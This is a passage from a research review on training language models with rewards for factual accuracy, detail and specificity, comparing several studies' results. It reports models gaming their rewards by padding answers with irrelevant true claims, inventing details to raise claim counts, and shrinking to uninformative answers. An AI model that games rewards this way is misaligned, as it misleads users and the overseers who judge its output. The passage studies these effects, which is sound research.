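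That estimate depends heavily on the 80%. If the share were 65%, form could explain the entire gain. Reference answers seem to be a particular problem in Natural Questions, the dataset with the largest gains. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that simple text matching rejected 37–39% of correct answers there, compared with 4–13% on TriviaQA and PopQA. A language model judging the answers should make fewer of these mistakes, but a human check of Natural Questions alone would be more convincing.

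When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by just 1.4 to 3.7 points. This counts against the idea that the models only learned the right wording, because the reward that most strongly favors the expected wording should then have produced a large gain. Yang and colleagues think it failed because too few answers earned a reward. A stricter standard can therefore make training less effective, even when the facts are the same.

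### Could the models be guessing better?

A model can also improve by learning which answers are common. PopQA questions follow fixed templates, and some templates, such as those for genres and occupations, have a few very common answers. Fine-tuning Qwen on the reference answers scored 22.1% on PopQA, almost as high as the 22.3% from training with the reward. For Llama, the scores were 29.5% and 31.4%. On Natural Questions, where the questions vary much more, fine-tuning was 10 to 17 points behind. Common answers, or the usual form of an answer, may therefore explain much of the gain on PopQA.

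Removing repeated facts doesn't fully prevent such guessing. Yang and colleagues treat "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" as different facts, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. Rewarding "J. K. Rowling" as the answer to one question could easily make the model more likely to give it for the other. The researchers could rule this out by removing every test question whose answer also appears in the training data.

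Two results make guessing a weaker explanation for the rest of the gain. Training on one dataset also raised accuracy on others with different kinds of questions. And in the controlled experiment, the model trained on questions about film directors, so it can't have learned from them which composers or capitals are common answers. Another check would be to test the trained models on events after their original training data ended. They can't have stored those facts, so any improvement would have to come from better guessing or better form.

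### A similar experiment with almost no gain

Yue and Vance trained two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the same three datasets. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. After training, they blocked the words "I don't know" so that the models had to answer every question. Models trained with the reference answers then scored within half a percentage point of the untrained models' accuracy. The same was true when a much stronger model did the grading. Overall, the graders' knowledge of the right answers led the models to correct only about one answer in 100 on new questions.

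The form of the answers carried over to new questions. One grader favoured longer answers, and Llama began to answer Natural Questions in full sentences that were twice as long as its earlier answers. It then correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Writing a longer answer may help the model recall the fact, or may just give it more chances to include the correct answer.

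Several differences could explain why Yang and colleagues found so much more improvement:

- Their models trained on up to 80,000 groups of answers, compared with about 3,800 for Yue and Vance.
- They used a much weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2.
- They gave nothing for "I don't know". A reward of 0.5 for abstaining leads training to replace unlikely answers with abstentions.
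- They did not correct the scores for right answers that their grader had rejected. Yue and Vance had another model check the rejected answers, which left less room for gains from form.

The light training is probably a large part of the explanation, since Yue and Vance found that their models changed few answers. When they removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, 22–94% of answers on new questions changed, but Llama's accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient grader. Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve recall, but only under some conditions.

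### Specific answers and unanswerable questions

None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding specificity. If the reference answer is "December 1, 1958", then "1958" and "May 19, 1958" may both earn 0. When the model gives the right date after training, the score doesn't show whether it corrected a wrong date or added a missing month and day. To separate the two, researchers would have to train copies of a model on the same questions with reference answers that differ in specificity, such as years and full dates.

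Accuracy also reveals little about how a model handles questions it can't answer. After training, Llama answered 46.4% of Natural Questions correctly, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the other 53.6% were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. Their reward still encouraged guessing. Trivia questions also nearly always have an answer, so a model may learn to assume that there is one. Before Ma and Hewitt trained it, GPT-OSS-20B denied that Canada had ever had a woman prime minister. Afterwards it correctly named Kim Campbell. The training may have improved its recall, or it may have taught the model to assume that questions have answers, in which case it might also invent a name for a country that has never had a woman prime minister.

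Two models can have similar accuracy but make very different numbers of errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3 8B rarely abstained on PopQA before training, and only 22% of its answers were right. After training with a reward for factual accuracy, it abstained on 55% of the questions and got 40% of the rest right. It got about 18% of all questions right and 27% wrong, so training removed most of the errors and lowered accuracy only a little.

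A model that abstains may still have stored the answer. In an experiment by Yue and Vance, a strict grader rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Llama then refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known before training, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of those it had refused to name.

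This is the clearest evidence so far that forcing a model to answer can bring out stored facts. But Llama's output had already shown that it stored these capitals, and only its training kept it from giving them.

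## What happens when detail itself is rewarded?

A long answer such as a biography has no single reference answer to match, so graders count its true and false claims instead. In one study, rewards that counted only supported claims made answers more detailed and more accurate, though some of the added claims were easy to get right and barely relevant to the question. Rewards that ignored truth led to many false or unnecessary claims. The best evidence that pressure for detail brings out knowledge comes from image labels rather than written answers.

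### Grading an answer claim by claim

VeriScore, a widely used grading method, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims that evidence could confirm.
2. A search engine looks for web pages about each claim.
3. A language model decides whether those pages support the claim.
4. The grader counts the supported claims (F) and all the claims (T).

The detail level is F, and the factual precision is F / T. The original program took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by checking many claims at once.

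The grader, VeriScore, is less reliable when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two people checked 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore counts a true claim as unsupported if its search finds no page that confirms it. This probably happens most often with obscure facts, so a reward based on VeriScore may penalize a model for recalling the kind of fact that pressure is supposed to bring out.

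Even with a perfect grader, we would still have to decide what to reward. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table compares four possible answers to that question, with invented counts. The formula in the next part explains the last column.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision and detail combined |
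|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.57 |
| Careful biography | 12 | 10 | 83% | 1.01 |
| Padded biography | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0.84 |
| Page on immigration law | 42 | 40 | 95% | 1.30 |

Most readers would want the careful biography, but it doesn't score highest on precision, number of claims, or number of supported claims. Rewarding precision alone favours the single sentence. Rewarding the number of claims favours the padded biography, even though half of it is false, and rewarding the number of supported claims favours the page on immigration law.

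Rewarding answers for overall quality, as rated by a language model judge, doesn't solve the problem either. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested such a reward on Qwen3 8B, and the share of false claims in the model's biographies rose from 76% to 80%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Three terms in one reward

Chen and colleagues' reward combines precision, detail and relevance:

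reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is close to precision, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. The second rewards supported claims, but each additional claim counts for less, so going from 10 to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. The third comes from a language model that compares the answer with one from the original model. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

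The last column of the table above shows the first two terms with λ = 0.1. The careful biography now scores higher than the padded one, but the page on immigration law still scores highest. Adding a relevance bonus of 0.1, the weight Chen and colleagues used, would not change that.

Llama 3.1 8B first learned from its own most accurate answers, then trained on about 4,000 questions with the reward. The table shows average results on six sets of questions, with different parts of the reward switched on. The last column is the share of comparisons in which a stronger judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

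| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

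Adding the detail term to the precision term raised both measures. The answers gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was true, compared with about 75% of the claims in answers without the detail term. That rate is suspiciously high, because the new claims should have been less reliable than the old ones if the model had been drawing on facts it could barely recall. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added general true statements that were less relevant to the question.

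When relevance was also rewarded, the detail term no longer improved precision. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so about 71% of the added claims were supported, nearly the same rate as in the rest of the answer. This is some of the better evidence for the retrieval view, because a model that invented its extra details would get far fewer of them right. But the judge rated these answers lower, which suggests that padding had returned. Counting only the added names, dates and places would show how much of the new detail was specific to the subject.

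Chen and colleagues chose the version with λ = 0 as their main model. It produced 23% more supported claims than the original, even though its reward had no separate term for detail. The reward's first term still favours detail slightly, because an answer with one claim scores 0.50 if that claim is true, while an answer with ten claims scores 0.91 if all ten are true. The effect is tiny for longer answers, where 30 true claims out of 30 score 0.97 and 60 out of 60 score 0.98.

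### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) tried to reproduce these gains. The table shows results before and after training. The two studies used different evaluation settings, so the changes after training are more comparable than the absolute results.

| Questions | Measure | Published | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Precision (%) | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
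| Biographies | Supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| General factual requests | Precision (%) | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| General factual requests | Supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

In the reproduction, precision rose by roughly a tenth of the published amount, and detail fell instead of rising. But the run lasted only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The average reward hardly changed. The researchers say their result applies to a tenth of the training and not to the method. The published settings they worked from also give the detail term a weight of zero, so the run probably didn't test that term.

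The fall in detail seems to come from the first stage of training. On the study's shared set of biographies, the original model averaged 12.0 supported claims per answer, which fell to 10.3 after training on example answers and 10.1 after reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall at the first stage, from 23.5 to 17.5, before their much longer reinforcement learning raised the number to 29.0. The reproduction may have stopped too early for the number to recover.

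It did find a side effect on short questions. The original model declined to answer 81% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the trained model declined 41%. The trained model gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones, or about 21 new errors for each new correct answer. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to guess, it made only two or three new errors for each new correct answer. Nearly all of the change appeared after the first stage, so the reward did not cause it. Learning to write long factual answers probably taught this model to attempt questions it couldn't answer.

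The researchers also counted filler, their term for true claims that don't address the question. They found it in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and answers with more of it received higher rewards. Other methods that produced long answers had filler in a similar share of biographies. The reward would therefore favor padding, but this short run doesn't show that it taught the model to pad.

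### When one false claim cancels the reward

A stricter reward gives 1 point to an answer with no errors and 0 to any other. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of earning the point, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. The simplest way to score better is to drop the least certain details.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used a reward of this kind in October 2025. The grader compares the whole answer with web documents and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction. After training, Qwen3 8B made 13.6 claims per biography, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is strong evidence for the fabrication view of that model's biographies, since more than two-thirds of the original claims had no basis and the model could drop most of them without losing what it knew.

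On more familiar subjects, the same kind of reward can also remove true details. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) required every claim to have support, with small penalties for bad formatting and thin answers. They tested Qwen3 4B on two sets of questions. The table shows claims per answer, calculated from the reported totals and accuracy.

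| Questions | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (a wide range of topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

The model dropped only false claims on biographies, but on LongFact it dropped about six true claims and two false ones. The difference probably reflects how much the model knows. When it knows little about a person, most of its doubtful claims are false, but when 90% of its claims about a topic are true, many of its doubtful ones are too. A strict reward can therefore make a model withhold facts it knows, and some pressure for detail might then bring them back.

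How far training can move the model also matters. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the researchers made this penalty three times weaker, the model earned its rewards with brief, uninformative answers. Wang and colleagues used no such penalty, which may be another reason their models lost true claims.

In August 2026, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues) reported an even sharper effect in *From Refuse to Richness*. When only fully supported answers earned a reward, one model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers had to penalize very short answers.

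### Paying for more claims

One remedy is to reward longer answers, which Wang and colleagues tried in two ways in a 2025 study. In the first, a judge compared each answer with one from the original model and rewarded it if it was more informative, ignoring accuracy. This hardly changed the number of claims. The researchers suspect the judge preferred the shorter answers anyway because the original model's long ones contained so many errors.

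The second reward was the number of claims in an answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers became longer, but this version was the least accurate on all three tests. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model can raise it by inventing details. The detail term in Chen and colleagues' reward counts only supported claims, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

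*From Refuse to Richness* tested a reward more similar to Chen and colleagues', along with rewards based on checklists. For each question, language models listed the points a good answer should cover, and the coverage score measures how many of them the answer includes. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. "Supported" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentences, and "sentences" is the average number of factual sentences per answer.

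| Reward | Qwen: supported | Qwen: sentences | Llama: supported | Llama: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 11.7 | 51.2 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8 | 19.9 | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| Coverage only | 9.7 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 17.8 |

The detail reward made Qwen's answers longer than the original model's but cut Llama's by more than half. The weights may explain why it didn't lengthen Llama's answers. One unsupported sentence lowered the reward by a full point, while going from 9 supported sentences to 19 raised it by only 0.07. Rewarding coverage alone roughly doubled the length of answers, and far fewer were free of errors. The mixed reward in the last row avoided both extremes.

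The most useful comparison for the retrieval view is between biographies written with and without a source document. With the document, the coverage reward raised Llama's coverage from 64% to 91% according to one judge and from 49% to 83% according to another. From memory, the rewarded model wrote two to three times as many factual sentences as before, but it had almost nothing correct to add. Its coverage stayed at about 9% according to the first judge and 1% according to the second.

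Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that small models have stored little about these people. A larger model might do better. But this is the clearest case in which researchers rewarded fuller answers, had the model answer from memory, and found that it wrote more without giving more of the requested facts.

Coverage rewards can also fill answers with unnecessary material. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cover checklists for medical questions. They measured precision more strictly than usual, counting a sentence towards it only if the sentence was both correct and necessary.

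| Reward | Coverage (%) | Correct and necessary (%) | Length | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

The coverage reward made answers nearly four times as long. If the sentences stayed about the same length, the correct and necessary content roughly doubled, while everything else grew about fivefold. So the model added useful content, but it also added so much other text that the judge almost always preferred the original answers.

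Ryu and colleagues fixed most of this by rewarding the harmonic mean of precision P and coverage R:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

This score is low if either number is low, so a model can't make up for padding by covering more points. The grader decides which sentences are necessary by giving each checklist point one unit of credit and dividing it among the sentences that address that point. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary.

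The new reward kept most of the gain in coverage. Compared with the coverage rewards, it raised conciseness ratings by 2.64 points on a seven-point scale and factual correctness ratings by 0.76. So padding was probably a bigger problem than false claims in these answers, although both got worse when the reward didn't account for them.

### Labels as specific as the model can manage

All these rewards set the same target for every question, whatever the model already knows. SpeciaRL, a method for labelling photographs, adjusts the target to each image. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) present it in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*. They developed it for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an image-reading model that often gave correct but overly general labels, such as "dog" for a Samoyed.

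During training, the model labels each photo ten times, and a language model compares each label with the correct one. The grades, from worst to best, are: wrong, abstention, generic, less specific, and exact or finer. The best of the ten attempts sets the standard for the others. For a photo of a golden-winged warbler, "bird" falls short if the best attempt is "warbler", and "warbler" falls short too if any attempt is "golden-winged warbler". The model never has to be more specific than its own best attempt, so it has less reason to invent a species.

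Angheben and colleagues trained the model only on photos of birds and tested it on flowers, food and pets. The table uses figures from the study's supplement. The first number in each cell is the percentage of labels that matched the reference label or were more specific, and the second is the percentage that were wrong.

| Method | Flowers | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47 / 13 | 33 / 13 | 38 / 20 |
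| Prompt to "be specific" | 64 / 15 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 20 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81 / 12 | 55 / 29 | 35 / 24 |
| SpeciaRL | 83 / 11 | 56 / 19 | 69 / 16 |
| Original model, best of 64 attempts | 83 / 3 | 67 / 0 | 73 / 1 |

These results are good evidence for the retrieval view. Training on birds can't have taught the model the names of flowers or dog breeds, so it must have known them already. Telling the original model to be specific raised the share of exact or finer labels by 6 to 16 percentage points, while wrong labels rose by at most about 2 points. The retrieval view predicts this immediate effect when a model habitually gives vague answers.

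SpeciaRL increased specificity further and reduced errors on flowers and pets. On food, errors rose from 13% to 19% even with its adjustable standard, compared with 29% under ordinary reinforcement learning.

The grading may have been too lenient on the finest labels. The grader compares two pieces of text and has no access to the photo. If the reference label is "magnolia" and the model answers "Magnolia stellata", the grader accepts the answer as more specific, but it can't check whether the flower is that species. After training, about 14% of the flower labels were finer than the reference, compared with 0.1% before, and some of them may be made up. But the gain doesn't depend on these labels, because the share of exact matches alone rose from 47% to 69%.

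The best-of-64 results also overstate what the model knows, since the grader picks the best attempt using the correct label. Recognising a flower in a photo is easier than recalling a birthday, because the photo contains evidence about the answer, while a question about Mark Bils contains almost none. The original image model was often vague, whereas the language models that Yona and colleagues tested were usually too specific already.

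Researchers could try the same reward on dates. Suppose a model has stored only that Bils was born in 1958, and its ten attempts include "1958" and several random days in that year. The chance that one of the days is right is less than 3%, so "1958" would nearly always be the best attempt and earn the reward. If the model had stored the full date and sometimes gave it, the full date would earn the reward instead. A lucky guess could occasionally do the same, but this reward would encourage guessing far less than one that accepts only the full date.

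### Informative descriptions with false specifics

In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers rewarded informative text without checking whether it was true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to translate a model's hidden states into ordinary language. They started with two copies of the model. One receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. If the rebuilt version is ĥ, the first copy's reward is

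reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reward is the negative squared distance between the two lists of numbers, so a closer match earns more. To score well, the description has to carry as much information about the hidden state as possible, but its sentences don't have to be true. Both copies first trained on summaries written by another model, which gave the descriptions a readable style.

The descriptions became more informative during training. The second copy could account for 30–40% of the variation in the hidden states at the start and 60–80% by the end. The descriptions also became more useful for predicting things the researchers already knew about the text or the model's behaviour. They saw this in all three Claude models they tested, although some gains were small. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%.

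However, the descriptions made many false claims about the text the model had been reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned.

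A false detail can still earn a reward if it helps the second copy rebuild the hidden state. For example, the name of a Korean chronicle points towards Korean history, even when the chronicle isn't in the text. To test how much such details contribute, the researchers deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt hidden state most, deleting false claims on a related subject damaged it less, and deleting unrelated false claims damaged it least. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims reliably.

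Some of the false claims may also reflect information that is actually in the hidden state. A model that reads about Korean records may well represent a famous chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The researchers could check the descriptions only against the text, not against everything the model associated with it.

Repetition was a better sign of truth than detail. When the researchers described the hidden states at ten neighbouring tokens, claims that appeared in several of the descriptions were more likely to be true. So they recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated points, and being suspicious of specific names or quotations. ChatGPT's answers about Bils followed a similar pattern, with the year right every time and the day wrong.
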